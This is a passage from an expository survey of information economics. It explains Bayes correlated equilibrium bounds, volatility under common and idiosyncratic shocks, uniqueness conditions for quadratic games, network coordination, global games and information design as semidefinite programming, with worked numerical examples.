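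### Why normal signals are enough

These derivations used only averages and the fact that the error in a player's estimate is uncorrelated with anything the player knows, including its own action. The conditions therefore hold for signals of any distribution, normal or not, as long as the variances are finite. As Miyashita points out, they also hold for equilibria in which actions are not linear in the signals.

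If the state is normal, normal signals can also produce every outcome that the conditions allow, as far as means, variances and correlations are concerned. Let σ_θ = 1 and give each player the signal s_i = θ + ε_i, where the noise has variance v and correlation ρ between players. Actions are proportional to signals, so

ρ_aθ² = 1/(1 + v) and ρ_a = ρ_aθ² + ρ(1 − ρ_aθ²).

v can be chosen to give ρ_aθ any value above zero. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 then moves ρ_a from its lowest permitted value, ρ_aθ², up to 1.

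Bergemann and Morris reach the same set with one private signal of precision β and one public signal of precision α, each with independent errors. For σ_θ = 1, the precisions that produce a given pair of correlations are

β = (1 − ρ_a)ρ_aθ²/M² and α = (1 − r)²(ρ_a − ρ_aθ²)ρ_aθ²/M²,

where M = (1 − ρ_a) + (1 − r)(ρ_a − ρ_aθ²). The middle row of the table has ρ_a = 0.75 and ρ_aθ² = 0.5, which gives β = 0.89 and α = 0.22. So players who see one signal each, with partly shared noise, behave as if they had a fairly good private signal and a poor public one. Data on actions and the state alone could not tell the two cases apart.

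Non-normal signals can still change the shape of the distribution of actions. Suppose a public announcement reveals only whether θ is above or below its mean. With r = s = 0.5, everyone then chooses 0.80 or −0.80. A normal public signal whose noise has variance 0.57 gives the same variance of actions (0.64) and the same correlations, but the actions follow a bell curve. How often actions exceed 1 therefore depends on which signal the players saw, while anything that depends only on means, variances and covariances, including expected quadratic payoffs, is the same under both.

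Miyashita and Ui prove in *LQG Information Design* (2023) that normal signals also suffice when a finite number of players have different payoffs and different states, with one obedience equation for each player. If the state is not normal, the three conditions still hold, but Bergemann and Morris note that some outcomes that satisfy them may not be achievable.

### When players have some known information

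The set of possible outcomes is often too large to be very useful. With r = s = 0.5 and σ_θ = 1, the variance of the average action can be anything from 0 to 1. But economists often know part of what people have seen. For instance, firms read official statistics, and each has its own sales records.

Suppose each player sees a private signal of precision β and a public signal of precision α, and may know more. A recommended action must then be optimal given these signals as well as the recommendation. Bergemann and Morris prove that the outcomes that remain possible are exactly those that can arise from private signals of precision at least β and public signals of precision at least α. The table gives lower bounds for r = s = 0.5 and σ_θ = 1.

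| Every player sees at least | Lowest ρ_aθ | Lowest ρ_a | Lowest variance of the average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A private signal of precision 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| A public signal of precision 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The known public signal has the larger effect on ρ_a because everybody responds to it, so actions cannot differ much. They can differ a little, since players may also have private signals that the economist does not know about. The known private signal instead rules out outcomes in which players act alike without following the state closely. For example, the outcome with ρ_a = 0.75 and ρ_aθ² = 0.5 requires a private precision of 0.89, and players with a private signal of precision 1 would rely on it too much to act so similarly.

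How much the known signals rule out depends on r. When players want to move together, they give their private signals little weight, so a known private signal excludes fewer outcomes and a known public signal excludes more. The opposite holds when actions are substitutes. Economists who observe actions can therefore learn something about r.

The same conditions clarify Morris and Shin's result that public information can do harm. Let s = 1 − r and σ_θ = 1, with r between 0 and 1, as in the beauty contest. Then σ_a = mρ_aθ, where m = (1 − r)/(1 − rρ_a) lies between 0 and 1, and the expected squared distance between an action and the state is

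E[(a_i − θ)²] = 1 − ρ_aθ²m(2 − m).

The loss never exceeds 1, its value when the players see no signals. So no signals of any kind can leave players in a beauty contest worse off than if they knew only the distribution of θ. Public news does harm only when it leads players to neglect private information they already have.

### Common and individual shocks

When there is one common state θ, the average action is most volatile if every player knows θ exactly. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2015), in *Information and volatility*, found that this no longer holds when each player also has a state of its own. Macroeconomists care about this case because a firm's productivity depends partly on the whole economy and partly on the firm itself, and they want to know how both kinds of shock affect total output.

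Let player i's state be θ_i = θ + ν_i. The common shock θ has standard deviation σ_θ, and the individual shock ν_i has standard deviation σ_ν and is independent across players. The best response is

a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ_i] + rE_i[A].

If everybody knows everything, the individual shocks cancel in the average and A = θ.

The case r = 0, in which each player simply estimates its own state, already contains the main result. Write σ_A for the standard deviation of the average action and σ_d for that of a player's deviation from it, a_i − A. The second condition becomes Var(a_i) = Cov(a_i, θ_i). The average action can be correlated with θ but not with any one player's ν_i, and the reverse is true of the deviations. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

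σ_A² + σ_d² ≤ σ_Aσ_θ + σ_dσ_ν.

Whatever the value of σ_d, the difference σ_dσ_ν − σ_d² is at most σ_ν²/4. Putting this into the inequality and solving for σ_A gives

σ_A ≤ ½[σ_θ + √(σ_θ² + σ_ν²)].

The upper limit exceeds σ_θ whenever there are individual shocks. To reach it, the average action must be perfectly correlated with θ, and each player's deviation from the average must be perfectly correlated with that player's ν_i. Each signal must therefore be a fixed, noise-free mixture of the two shocks, such as tθ + ν_i, where t sets the relative weight on θ. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris give the weights that make the average action most volatile, which correspond to t = 1 + √(1 + σ_ν²/σ_θ²).

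The table compares several signals for σ_θ² = 1 and σ_ν² = 3, where this formula gives t = 3.

| Player i's signal | Player i's action | Variance of the average action | Variance around the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | θ | 1 | 0 |
| ν_i | ν_i | 0 | 3 |
| θ + ν_i | θ + ν_i | 1 | 3 |
| 3θ + ν_i | 1.5θ + 0.5ν_i | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.46θ + ν_i | 0.5θ + 1.08ν_i | 0.25 | 3.48 |

A player who sees the signal 3θ + ν_i cannot tell the two shocks apart. A reading of 3 could mean that θ has risen by 1, making the player's state 1, or that ν_i has risen by 3, making it 3. The player's best estimate of its state is 1.5. If the cause is θ, every player sees the same reading and makes the same overestimate, so the average action rises by 1.5 when it should rise by 1. If the cause is ν_i, the player underestimates its state, but these individual errors cancel across the population.

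A larger t makes the signal respond more strongly to the common shock, but beyond t = 1 it also makes the signal less informative about θ_i, so players respond to it less. If t is very large, the signal reveals θ and the excess volatility disappears. Signals with t below 1 have the reverse effect of the signal 3θ + ν_i, making players overreact to their individual shocks. The last row of the table shows the signal that makes players' actions differ most.

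Even a very small common shock can produce large fluctuations. With σ_θ = 0.1 and σ_ν² = 3, the most confusing signal gives the average action a standard deviation of 0.92, more than nine times that of the shock. As σ_θ approaches zero, the largest possible variance of the average action approaches σ_ν²/4, which is 0.75 in this example.

A shared error can replace the common shock. If there is no common shock and players see ν_i + z, where z is a shared error with variance 3, each chooses half its signal. The average action has a variance of 0.75, although nothing that affects the whole economy has changed. Pavan and Vives (2015), in *Information, Coordination, and Market Frictions*, connect this to work by George-Marios Angeletos and Jennifer La'O, in which such shared errors, or "sentiments", cause fluctuations in total output.

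Pavan and Vives also point out the resemblance to Robert Lucas's 1972 explanation of how changes in the money supply affect output. Firms in his model see one price, which moves with both labour market conditions and the money supply. They would ignore monetary changes if they could recognise them, but they can't, so they respond to both kinds of change in the same way.

For other values of r, the same steps give

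σ_A ≤ ½[σ_θ + √(σ_θ² + (1 − r)σ_ν²)].

With the table's variances, the largest possible variance of the average action is 1.67 at r = 0.5, 2.25 at r = 0 and 3.32 at r = −1. Players who want to move together respond less to their individual shocks, so confusion can move the average action less. This maximum grows without limit as individual shocks become more variable. Miao, Wu and Young (2021), in *Macro-financial volatility under dispersed information*, find a similar effect in a stock market model, where share price volatility becomes arbitrarily large as individual shocks do.

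These bounds are useful even if nobody wants the economy to be volatile, because they limit what any information structure can do. They are a poor guide to how volatile the economy is likely to be, because the signals that reach them are so specific. A more natural assumption is that each firm knows its own state exactly but not how much of it is common. At r = 0, this produces no excess volatility, as the third row of the table shows. At r = −1, a firm with a high θ_i attributes most of it to its own luck, expects its rivals to expand only a little, and so expands a lot. Its rivals do the same, so the average action becomes 1.6θ, with a variance of 2.56 instead of 1. At r = 0.5, each firm expects the others to respond weakly and holds back, so the variance falls to 0.33.

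## Players who all differ: existence and uniqueness, 2016–2026

In most of the games so far, either every player had the same payoffs or the interaction coefficients were small enough for Başar's contraction argument. Real markets often fit neither case, because one dealer may trade with dozens of others and another with only two, and a firm may want to match one rival and avoid another. Since 2016, economists have worked out when such games have an equilibrium and when it is unique.

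### How a linear equilibrium can fail

In the two-firm game, the coefficients of a linear equilibrium must solve

b_1 = (1 − r)κ + rλb_2 and b_2 = (1 − r)κ + rλb_1.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and r = 2, so each player wants to move two units for every unit it expects from the other. The equations become b_1 = b_2 − κ and b_2 = b_1 − κ. Each coefficient would have to be smaller than the other, so no linear equilibrium exists. With r = −2, both equations become b_1 + b_2 = 3κ, and every pair of coefficients that satisfies this is an equilibrium. If κ = 0.5, both coefficients may be 0.75, or player 1 may ignore its signal while player 2 has a coefficient of 1.5.

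In the first case, there is no equilibrium in nonlinear rules with finite variance either. For any such rule, let b_i = Cov(a_i, s_i)/Var(s_i), which measures how strongly the action follows the signal on average. Since Cov(E_1[a_2], s_1) = Cov(a_2, s_1) = λCov(a_2, s_2), b_1 and b_2 must satisfy the same two equations in equilibrium, and those equations have no solution.

Both failures occur only when rλ is exactly 1 or −1. If r is slightly different, there is exactly one linear equilibrium, though it may have an unusual coefficient. With κ = λ = 0.5, b is −9 at r = 1.9 and 11 at r = 2.1. The equilibrium at r = 2.1 is also unstable, because if player 2 raises its coefficient by 1, player 1's best response is to raise its own by 1.05.

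A game with one linear equilibrium may also have nonlinear ones. With r = 4 and κ = λ = 0.5, the only linear equilibrium has b = 1.5, but

a_i = 1.5s_i + c(s_i² − Var(s_i))

is an equilibrium for every number c. Given s_i, the expected value of s_j² − Var(s_j) is λ² times s_i² − Var(s_i), and rλ² = 1, so the extra term reproduces itself.

### A condition on payoffs alone

Let each of n players have the best response

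a_i = w_iE_i[θ] + Σ_j r_ijE_i[a_j],

where r_ij is the change in player i's best action when it expects one more unit from player j. The coefficients r_ij and r_ji may differ in size and sign. In 2016 Takashi Ui found a condition on these coefficients that guarantees exactly one equilibrium among all rules, linear or not, whatever the players' signals. For quadratic payoffs it requires that

Σ_i d_i² − Σ_{i≠j} r_ijd_id_j

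be positive for every list of numbers d_1, …, d_n that are not all zero.

Uniqueness follows from the argument Li and his co-authors used for oligopoly. If d_i is the difference between player i's actions in two equilibria, the same steps show that the expression above has expected value zero, which under Ui's condition is possible only if every d_i is always zero. In a team, r_ij equals r_ji and the expression is twice the quadratic part of the team's loss, so Ui's condition extends Radner's convexity requirement to players without a common goal.

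Uniqueness does not depend on the units used to measure the players' actions, and changing one player's units multiplies r_12 by some number and divides r_21 by it. With well-chosen units, the condition for two players becomes r_12r_21 < 1, whereas Başar's contraction argument required |r_12r_21| < 1. The difference matters when player 1 wants to match player 2's action and player 2 wants to move away from player 1's. With r_12 = 3 and r_21 = −3, there is always exactly one equilibrium, even though repeated best responses may move further and further from it.

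Ui's condition also holds for any number of quantity-setting firms with r = −0.5 between each pair, because the expression is then ½Σd_i² + ½(Σd_i)², which is always positive. Strategic substitutes can be arbitrarily strong if they are mutual and equal across all pairs and each player also counts in the average it responds to, as in a large population. Strong mutual substitutes between just two players violate the condition, as in the earlier example with r = −2.

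### A formula for any finite number of players

For a particular set of signals, a game can have exactly one linear equilibrium even if it violates Ui's condition. In *Quadratic Games*, Lambert and colleagues give an exact test and a formula. Let each signal s_i be a list of numbers, measured from their means, and define

K_i = Var(s_i)⁻¹Cov(s_i, θ) and Λ_ij = Var(s_i)⁻¹Cov(s_i, s_j).

With one number per signal, these are κ and λ. If player i uses the list of weights b_i, matching coefficients gives

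b_i = w_iK_i + Σ_j r_ijΛ_ijb_j.

Now join all the lists b_i into one long list b and all the w_iK_i into K, and let M be the matrix with blocks r_ijΛ_ij. The equations become b = K + Mb, so

b = (I − M)⁻¹K,

where I is the identity matrix. There is exactly one linear equilibrium if I − M has an inverse and the matrix that determines the constant terms, I minus the matrix of the r_ij, has one too. Otherwise there are either no linear equilibria or infinitely many.

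Failures are exceptional. If every r_ij is multiplied by the same number t, the determinant of I − tM is a polynomial in t that equals 1 at t = 0, so it is zero for at most finitely many values of t. The same holds for the constant terms. In the two-firm game the determinant is 1 − t²r²λ², which for r = 2 and λ = 0.5 is zero only at t = 1 and t = −1.

In some kinds of game, existence and uniqueness hold without exception. Lambert and colleagues prove that quantity-setting firms have exactly one equilibrium if their signals take finitely many values, even if the firms are unsure how steeply the price falls with output. The test for this is whether a matrix has an inverse. The matrix does not depend on the level of demand, so the proof sets demand and the constant part of unit costs to zero. Any output then pushes the price below zero, so the firms' combined profit cannot be positive. Each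 firm can guarantee itself zero profit by producing nothing, so producing nothing is the only equilibrium. The matrix therefore has an inverse, and the original game also has exactly one equilibrium. A similar proof shows that beauty contests always have exactly one linear equilibrium when each player puts some weight on the state and non-negative weights on the others' actions.

The formula requires only that conditional means be linear, which holds for many distributions besides the normal. If several independent variables have arbitrary distributions and each player sees some of them, a player's estimate of another's signal is linear. It is also linear if player 1 sees two independent draws from one distribution and player 2 sees only their sum. A signal with finitely many values can be written as a list with a 1 in the position of the observed value and 0s elsewhere. Every function of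 such a signal is linear in the list, so the formula covers all finite information structures, and the linear equilibrium is the only equilibrium.

Normality still matters for how well a market combines information. Suppose two groups of firms each see a different toss of a fair coin, and demand is high if the two tosses match and low if they don't. Together the groups know demand exactly, but neither group learns anything about it from its own toss, so output never responds to demand, however many firms there are. Lambert and colleagues show that, when all firms have the same constant unit cost, total output in a large market approaches the best estimate of efficient output that is a sum of separate functions of each group's signal. With normal variables, the best estimate from all the signals together is always such a sum, so no information is lost.

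Players may also be unsure how much others care about coordination. In an example by Lambert and colleagues, each player's r is high or low with equal probability, and players know only their own. The table uses the example's formulas with r values of 0.8 and 0.2, independent errors and κ = 0.5.

| Players' values of r | Response if r = 0.8 | Response if r = 0.2 | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
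| All 0.5 | – | – | 0.333 |
| Independent of one another | 0.233 | 0.433 | 0.333 |
| Always the same for everyone | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.306 |

When players' values of r are independent, the average response is the same as if everyone had the average r. When the values are correlated, a player with a high r expects others to have a high r too, and so to respond little to their signals. The player then responds even less, and the average response falls.

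Games with varying coefficients also help analyze payoffs that are not quadratic. Suppose a game with smooth payoffs and finitely many signals has a known equilibrium, and the payoffs then change slightly. To a first approximation, the equilibrium actions shift by the amounts that solve a quadratic game. The interaction coefficients of that game are ratios of second derivatives of the original payoffs. These derivatives generally depend on the signals, so a theory with fixed coefficients would not cover this case.

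### A continuum of different players

The large populations in earlier sections had identical payoffs and signals of equal quality. Miyashita drops both assumptions. Each player is a point i between 0 and 1 and has the best response

a_i = w(i)E_i[θ] + ∫r(i, j)E_i[a_j]dj,

plus a constant that may differ between players. The function r(i, j) measures the influence of player j on player i, and can be positive for some pairs and negative for others. The state and the signals form a Gaussian process, a possibly infinite family of random variables of which any finite number are jointly normal.

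Two functions take the place of the covariance matrix used for a finite list of variables. One gives the covariance of each player's signal with θ, and the other gives the covariance between any two players' signals. Rescaling each signal to have variance 1 turns these into P_θ(i), the correlation of player i's signal with θ, and P(i, j), the correlation between the signals of players i and j. P can be any symmetric function that never implies a negative variance for a weighted sum of signals. If signals have several components, P_θ(i) is a list and P(i, j) is a matrix.

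Matching coefficients now gives an integral equation for b(i), the weight that player i puts on its rescaled signal:

b(i) = w(i)σ_θP_θ(i) + ∫r(i, j)P(i, j)b(j)dj.

The first term is player i's response to its estimate of the state. The integral adds up player i's responses to every other player j, each weighted by how much j's signal moves with i's. Mean actions solve a separate equation that does not involve the signals.

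For example, suppose that r(i, j) is the same number r for every pair, that w = 1 − r, and that players have independent errors of different sizes. P(i, j) is then P_θ(i)P_θ(j), and the weight on the original signal works out as

κ_i(1 − r)/(1 − rκ̄),

where κ_i is player i's own κ and κ̄ is the population average. Suppose half the players have κ_i = 0.75 and the rest have 0.25. With r = 0.5, their weights are 0.5 and 0.167, and with r = −0.5 they are 0.9 and 0.3. How well informed the others are affects a player only through the average.

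Miyashita proves that almost every game of this kind has exactly one linear equilibrium. The theorem puts no limit on the size or sign of r(i, j), and his later results about inferring signals from behaviour depend on it. The integral equation has exactly one solution unless the operator that maps b to ∫r(i, j)P(i, j)b(j)dj has 1 as an eigenvalue, meaning that it leaves some nonzero function unchanged. In the two-firm game the eigenvalues are rλ and −rλ. With a continuum there may be infinitely many eigenvalues, but they can cluster only around zero, so only finitely many are near 1. Multiplying r(i, j) by a suitable number very close to 1 therefore ensures that none equals 1.

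"Almost every" here means that any game without a unique linear equilibrium has games arbitrarily close to it that do have one, and that any game with a unique linear equilibrium still has one after a small enough change. The term refers to closeness, not probability. The result does not rule out extreme equilibria such as b = 11 in the two-firm game.

The equilibrium also changes continuously with the payoffs and correlations, which links the continuum to games with finitely many players. If the population is divided into n equal groups, and everyone in a group has the same payoffs and sees the same signal, each group acts like a single player in an n-player game. As n grows and the groups come to resemble the original population, the equilibria approach that of the continuum. With r = κ = 0.5 and errors that are independent between groups, the weight on the signal is 0.400 with two groups,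 0.345 with ten, 0.334 with a hundred and 0.333 in the continuum.

### Averaging infinitely many errors

The earlier derivations for large populations assumed that private errors cancel out in the average action. For a thousand players with independent errors of variance v, the average error has variance v/1000, so this is nearly true. With a continuum of players, the average is an integral, and the ordinary integral is usually undefined. In any single draw of the errors, neighboring players have unrelated errors, so a graph of the error against the player index i jumps everywhere.

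Miyashita and Ui (2024), in *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games*, point out that assuming the errors average to zero conflicts with using the ordinary integral. If the errors must average to zero over every part of the population in each draw, they can hardly vary between players.

Their solution uses a definition that the mathematician B. J. Pettis proposed in 1938. It does not add up the actions in each draw. It defines the average action ā as the random variable for which

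E[Zā] = ∫E[Za_j]dj

holds for every random variable Z with finite variance. The right-hand side is an integral of ordinary numbers, which usually vary smoothly between players even if the actions do not.

This definition makes independent errors cancel. The squared covariances of Z with the errors add up to at most v times the variance of Z, so Z can be correlated with only countably many of the errors. Countably many points have no weight in an integral from 0 to 1, so the right-hand side is zero for every Z. Taking Z to be the average error shows that the average error has zero variance.

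Choosing a Z that depends only on player i's signal gives E_i[ā] = ∫E_i[a_j]dj, so a player's estimate of the average action is the average of its estimates of individual actions. This step produces Miyashita's integral equation. The definition does not give the average a meaning in each individual draw, but best responses depend only on expectations of this kind.

Miyashita and Ui also extend uniqueness among all rules to a continuum of players. They require ∫∫f(i)r(i, j)f(j)didj to stay below 1 for every function f whose square averages 1. Under this condition and some technical ones, exactly one equilibrium exists for any signals, normal or not. If r(i, j) is a constant r, then r must be below 1. The condition limits complements but not substitutes, since a large negative r(i, j) between all pairs only lowers the integral. If the two players in each pair influence each other equally, the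 condition is also necessary. When it fails, some signals lead to either no equilibrium or a continuum of them.

### Coordination on a network

The interaction coefficients of a network record who wants to coordinate with whom. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, uses them to study when public information does harm. Player i's loss is

(1 − Σ_jr_ij)(a_i − θ)² + Σ_jr_ij(a_i − a_j)²,

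where the r_ij are not negative and add up to less than 1 for each player. Everyone sees a public signal y and a private signal x_i, with the errors of Morris and Shin's model, and κ is again the private signal's share of the total precision. Let g_i be the weight that player i puts on y. Matching coefficients gives

g_i = (1 − κ) + κΣ_jr_ijg_j.

The solution is g_i = (1 − κ)c_i, where

c_i = 1 + κΣ_jr_ij + κ²Σ_jΣ_kr_ijr_jk + …

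Network researchers call c_i Katz–Bonacich centrality. It sums the chains of coordination that start from player i, giving longer chains less weight. For example, player i may want to match j, who wants to match k. Each link makes the public signal more useful because everyone along the chain has seen it. This sum is Harsanyi's regress with its terms spread over a network.

In Murayama's main example, Bob and Carol want to match each other and Ann wants to match Bob, but nobody tries to match Ann. Suppose κ = 0.9, so the public signal is one ninth as precise as a private one. Suppose also that Bob and Carol have coefficients of 0.95 for each other, and Ann has a coefficient of 0.2 for Bob. Bob and Carol then each have a centrality of 6.90, and Ann has a centrality of 2.24. Bob and Carol therefore each put a weight of 0.69 on the public signal and Ann puts a weight of 0.22 on it, although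 the best estimate of θ gives it only 0.1.

The table shows the expected losses when each private error has variance 1. In the last row, Carol sees her own equally precise signal instead of y.

| Signals besides the private ones | Ann's loss | Bob's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| All three see y | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| Ann and Bob see y, Carol sees a separate signal | 1.04 | 1.76 |

The public signal helps Bob and Carol greatly because it lets them act alike. It hurts Ann because Bob's action follows the error in y, and she must either follow the error too or choose an action far from his. The last two rows differ only in correlation, and each player knows as much about θ in one as in the other. But Ann is better off without the public signal if Bob and Carol share it, and better off with it if they don't.

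The public signal lowers the group's total loss when there is one Ann but raises it when there are 18 or more. Morris and Shin's result depended on a measure of welfare that gives no value to players moving closer together. Here welfare counts every player's full loss, and the harm comes from the shape of the network. Murayama shows that publishing the signal benefits everyone if every player's coefficients add up to the same total. Ann can lose only if the public signal is less than about 0.24 times as precise as a private one, so Svensson's objection that public information is rarely that imprecise also applies here.

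The efficient use of information is the equilibrium of a different network, in which r_ij becomes

(r_ij + r_ji)/(1 + Σ_kr_ki).

The numerator includes the other player's wish to match player i. The denominator grows with the number of people who follow player i, which lowers each of player i's coefficients. With 18 Anns, Bob's coefficient for Carol should be 0.34 instead of 0.95, and his weight on the public signal should be 0.30 instead of 0.69.

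The same conflict affects information sharing. If Ann alone had the signal y, her loss would fall to 1.10 if she kept it private and rise to 1.37 if she published it. She would therefore keep it private, although Bob and Carol would each gain about 1.55 if she published it.

### What players learn from neighbours

Networks can also carry information. Pin (2026), in *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs*, lets players tell their neighbours what they have seen. In one example three players stand in a line, so that player 2 talks to both of the others, who do not talk to each other. The state and each error have variance 1, and each player puts equal weight on θ and on the average action of its neighbours (r = 0.5). If everyone tells the truth, the only equilibrium is

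a_1 = 0.30s_1 + 0.35s_2,
a_2 = 0.20s_1 + 0.30s_2 + 0.20s_3,

with player 3's rule the mirror image of player 1's. Player 1 gives its neighbour's signal more weight than its own, though they are equally precise, because all three players know s_2 and only two know s_1.

Player 1 would do better still by exaggerating, because it wants player 2 to respond more strongly to s_1. Its best report is 1.25s_1, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium on the line, but exaggerating lowers player 1's expected loss by only 0.0025, from 0.390. If all three could talk to one another, everyone would know every signal and choose the same estimate, and nobody would have a reason to lie.

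Pin argues that this favours closed groups in which everybody talks to everybody, and that the best-informed players will group together. Suppose two players have signals of precision 4, two have signals of precision 1, and links are so costly that groups can have only two members. The better-informed players pair up because each then has an expected squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.17 in a mixed pair. The other two have errors of 0.33 each. The four errors total 0.89, compared with 0.67 if both pairs were mixed.

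*Bayesian Quadratic Network Game Filters* (Eksin, Molavi and colleagues, 2013) studies players who repeat the same quadratic game without talking, but see their neighbours' actions after each round. If all players use linear rules, each observed action is a known weighted sum of private signals, so beliefs stay normal and a player can update them with the formula for conditional means. To know the weights, a player must work out everyone's estimates and rules in every round, which is possible only because all players know the network and the precision of every signal.

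Eksin and colleagues simulated quantity-setting firms arranged in a line of five, a star of five and a ring of ten. In all three networks, the firms' outputs reached the level they would have chosen after pooling all their signals, in as many rounds as there are links between the two most distant firms. In the star, the outer firms learned the average signal but not the individual ones, and they needed only the average. However, the firms in this model maximise each round's payoff and ignore how their actions affect what others will believe. Babichenko's information wedge measures this effect.

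### Yes-or-no choices

In all these games, the correlation between signals changes how strongly players respond, but under Ui's condition it never changes the number of equilibria. It can change that number when players must choose between two actions. Suppose two players each decide whether to invest in a project. Staying out pays nothing. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. If both players know that θ lies between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which both stay out.

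In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little private noise in the players' signals, which makes this a global game, can leave only one equilibrium. A player invests if their estimate of θ exceeds the probability that the other stays out. If both players invest only when their signal is above some cutoff, a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between investing and staying out.

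In the table, θ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. Each signal's error also has standard deviation 0.25, so κ = 0.5. Only the error correlation ρ varies.

| ρ | λ | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.32, 0.50 and 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | any number from −0.50 to 1.50 |

With independent errors there is one equilibrium in which each player invests about 99% of the time, one in which each invests about 1% of the time, and one in between. At ρ = 0.5 only the middle one remains. For λ below 1, there is more than one cutoff exactly when

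(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) > 2πσ_θ²κ.

In the example, the condition requires ρ to be below about 0.34. It also gives Carlsson and van Damme's result, because as independent errors become very small, λ approaches 1 and the left-hand side approaches zero.

To see why correlation removes the extreme equilibria, take a player whose signal is −0.32. If the errors are independent, the player thinks its own signal is unusually low and the other's is probably higher. It therefore expects the other to invest, which makes investing worthwhile even though its estimate of θ is only 0.09. If the errors are correlated, the player thinks the other's signal is more likely to be close to the cutoff too, so the other may stay out. When the errors are identical, each player knows exactly what the other has seen, so any cutoff that both expect is an equilibrium, as long as the estimate of θ at that cutoff is between 0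 and 1.

In the bank-run example of Basak and colleagues, a run stops being an equilibrium when the correlation rises, because the correlation alone does not determine how likely a depositor thinks the other is to run. With normal signals, κ and λ do determine such probabilities. Even so, as ρ rises from 0 to 1 in the investment game, the number of equilibria first falls from three to one, and at ρ = 1 there are infinitely many.

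## Choosing the signals to steer behaviour, 2018–2026

In many markets, someone decides what the players will know, a choice economists call information design. A trade association chooses which figures to return to its members, and an online marketplace chooses what to tell each seller about demand. The designer first publicly commits to a rule that fixes what each player learns in each state. The state is then drawn, each player receives a signal, and the players play the resulting equilibrium. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied the single-player case in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion. With several players, the designer also controls how much each one knows about the others' signals.

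### A problem to solve by hand

Suppose a large number of firms sell the same product at a price of θ − 3A, where A is average output, and a firm producing a_i has a cost of ½a_i². Each firm's best response is

a_i = E_i[θ] − 3E_i[A],

so r = −3. Let Var(θ) = 1 and measure everything from its mean. A firm's output equals the price it expects, so its expected revenue is the variance of its output and its expected cost is half of that. Expected profit is therefore half the variance of output, plus a constant that no signals can change.

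A trade association knows θ and wants the industry to earn as much as possible. The moment conditions of Bergemann and Morris show what it can achieve. Here they become

Var(a_i) = ρ_aθ²/(1 + 3ρ_a)² and ρ_aθ² ≤ ρ_a.

Profit rises with the correlation between a firm's output and demand, and falls with the correlation between firms' outputs. The association should therefore set ρ_aθ² to its maximum, ρ_a. If both equal x, the variance of output is x/(1 + 3x)². This is 1/16 if every firm learns θ, since x is then 1, but it is largest at x = 1/3, where it equals 1/12. The association can achieve this by sending each firm θ plus independent noise of variance 2, which makes x = 1/(1 + 2).

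| What each firm learns | Rise in average output per unit of θ | Rise in price per unit of θ | Variance of a firm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| θ exactly | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| θ plus its own noise of variance 2 | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| θ plus a shared noise of variance 2 | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.021 |

When all firms know that demand is strong, they expand together and push the price back down. Private noise makes each firm less sure that the others have seen the same good news, so total output responds less and the price rises more. Firms then produce too much or too little at random, which raises their costs, but the industry still earns a third more than under full disclosure. Shared noise does not have this benefit because firms that see the same figure still move together.

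Bergemann and Morris solve the problem for every r. Full disclosure is best for firms when r is at least −1, and signals with independent private noise are best when r is lower.

This changes the older finding that firms should not share forecasts. Clarke had found that quantity-setting firms never gain from pooling their forecasts, and Kirby had found that firms with rising marginal costs should pool either everything or nothing. In their models, the association returned the same figure to every member. Suppose each firm in the example has its own forecast with noise of variance 5. The variance of output is 0.074 if the firms keep their forecasts private and 0.063 if they pool them. But the association can collect the forecasts, work out θ, and send each firm a second signal with independent noise of variance 10/3. The two signals together are as precise as one with noise of variance 2,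 so the variance of output rises to 0.083.

Clarke's conclusion still holds if the firms' own forecasts are good. When the noise in those forecasts has variance 1, the firms already know more than is best for the industry, and the association cannot take that information away. Bergemann and Morris note that the best signals have negatively correlated errors when there are only a few firms and their products are strong substitutes.

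### Design as a semidefinite program

The hand calculation needed only two correlations because all firms were alike. When players differ, the designer must track the variance of each action, the covariance between every pair of actions, and the covariance between each action and the state. With ten players and one state, there are 65 such numbers.

Each player's obedience condition is a linear equation in these covariances. The covariances must also form a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that no weighted sum of the actions and the state has a negative variance. Any weighted average of two matrices that meet both requirements also meets them, so the permitted matrices form a convex set. Signals cannot change the average actions, so the expected value of any quadratic goal is a weighted sum of the covariances plus a constant.

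The designer therefore maximises a linear function over a convex set of matrices. This is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of linear programming that standard software can solve quickly. Because the problem is convex, a solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best overall, which was not true of the search for good rules in Witsenhausen's problem.

Tamura (2012), in *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*, applied semidefinite programming to a designer who makes public announcements about a state with several components, and returned to the subject in 2018. In one of Tamura's examples, two sales agents face different market conditions, θ_1 and θ_2. Each wants its action to match its own market and also to match the other agent's action. If the agents care equally about the two aims, agent i's loss is

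(a_i − θ_i)² + (a_1 − a_2)².

Their employer's loss is the sum of (a_1 − θ_1)² and (a_2 − θ_2)² plus d times (a_1 − a_2)², where d measures how much the employer cares about a uniform approach. Let m_1 and m_2 be the agents' estimates of the two conditions after the announcement. In equilibrium agent 1 chooses (2m_1 + m_2)/3, and substituting this into the employer's loss shows that the announcement is worth

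½E[(m_1 + m_2)²] + [(5 − 2d)/18]E[(m_1 − m_2)²]

to the employer. News about the sum of the two conditions always helps. News about the difference between them helps if d is below 2.5 and hurts if d is above it, because the agents then drift further apart than the employer wants. The employer should thus announce both conditions in the first case and only their average in the second.

Tamura's general result has the same structure. The program gives an upper limit on what the designer can gain, whatever the distribution of the state. If the state is normally distributed, the designer can reach this limit by announcing suitable weighted sums of the state's components.

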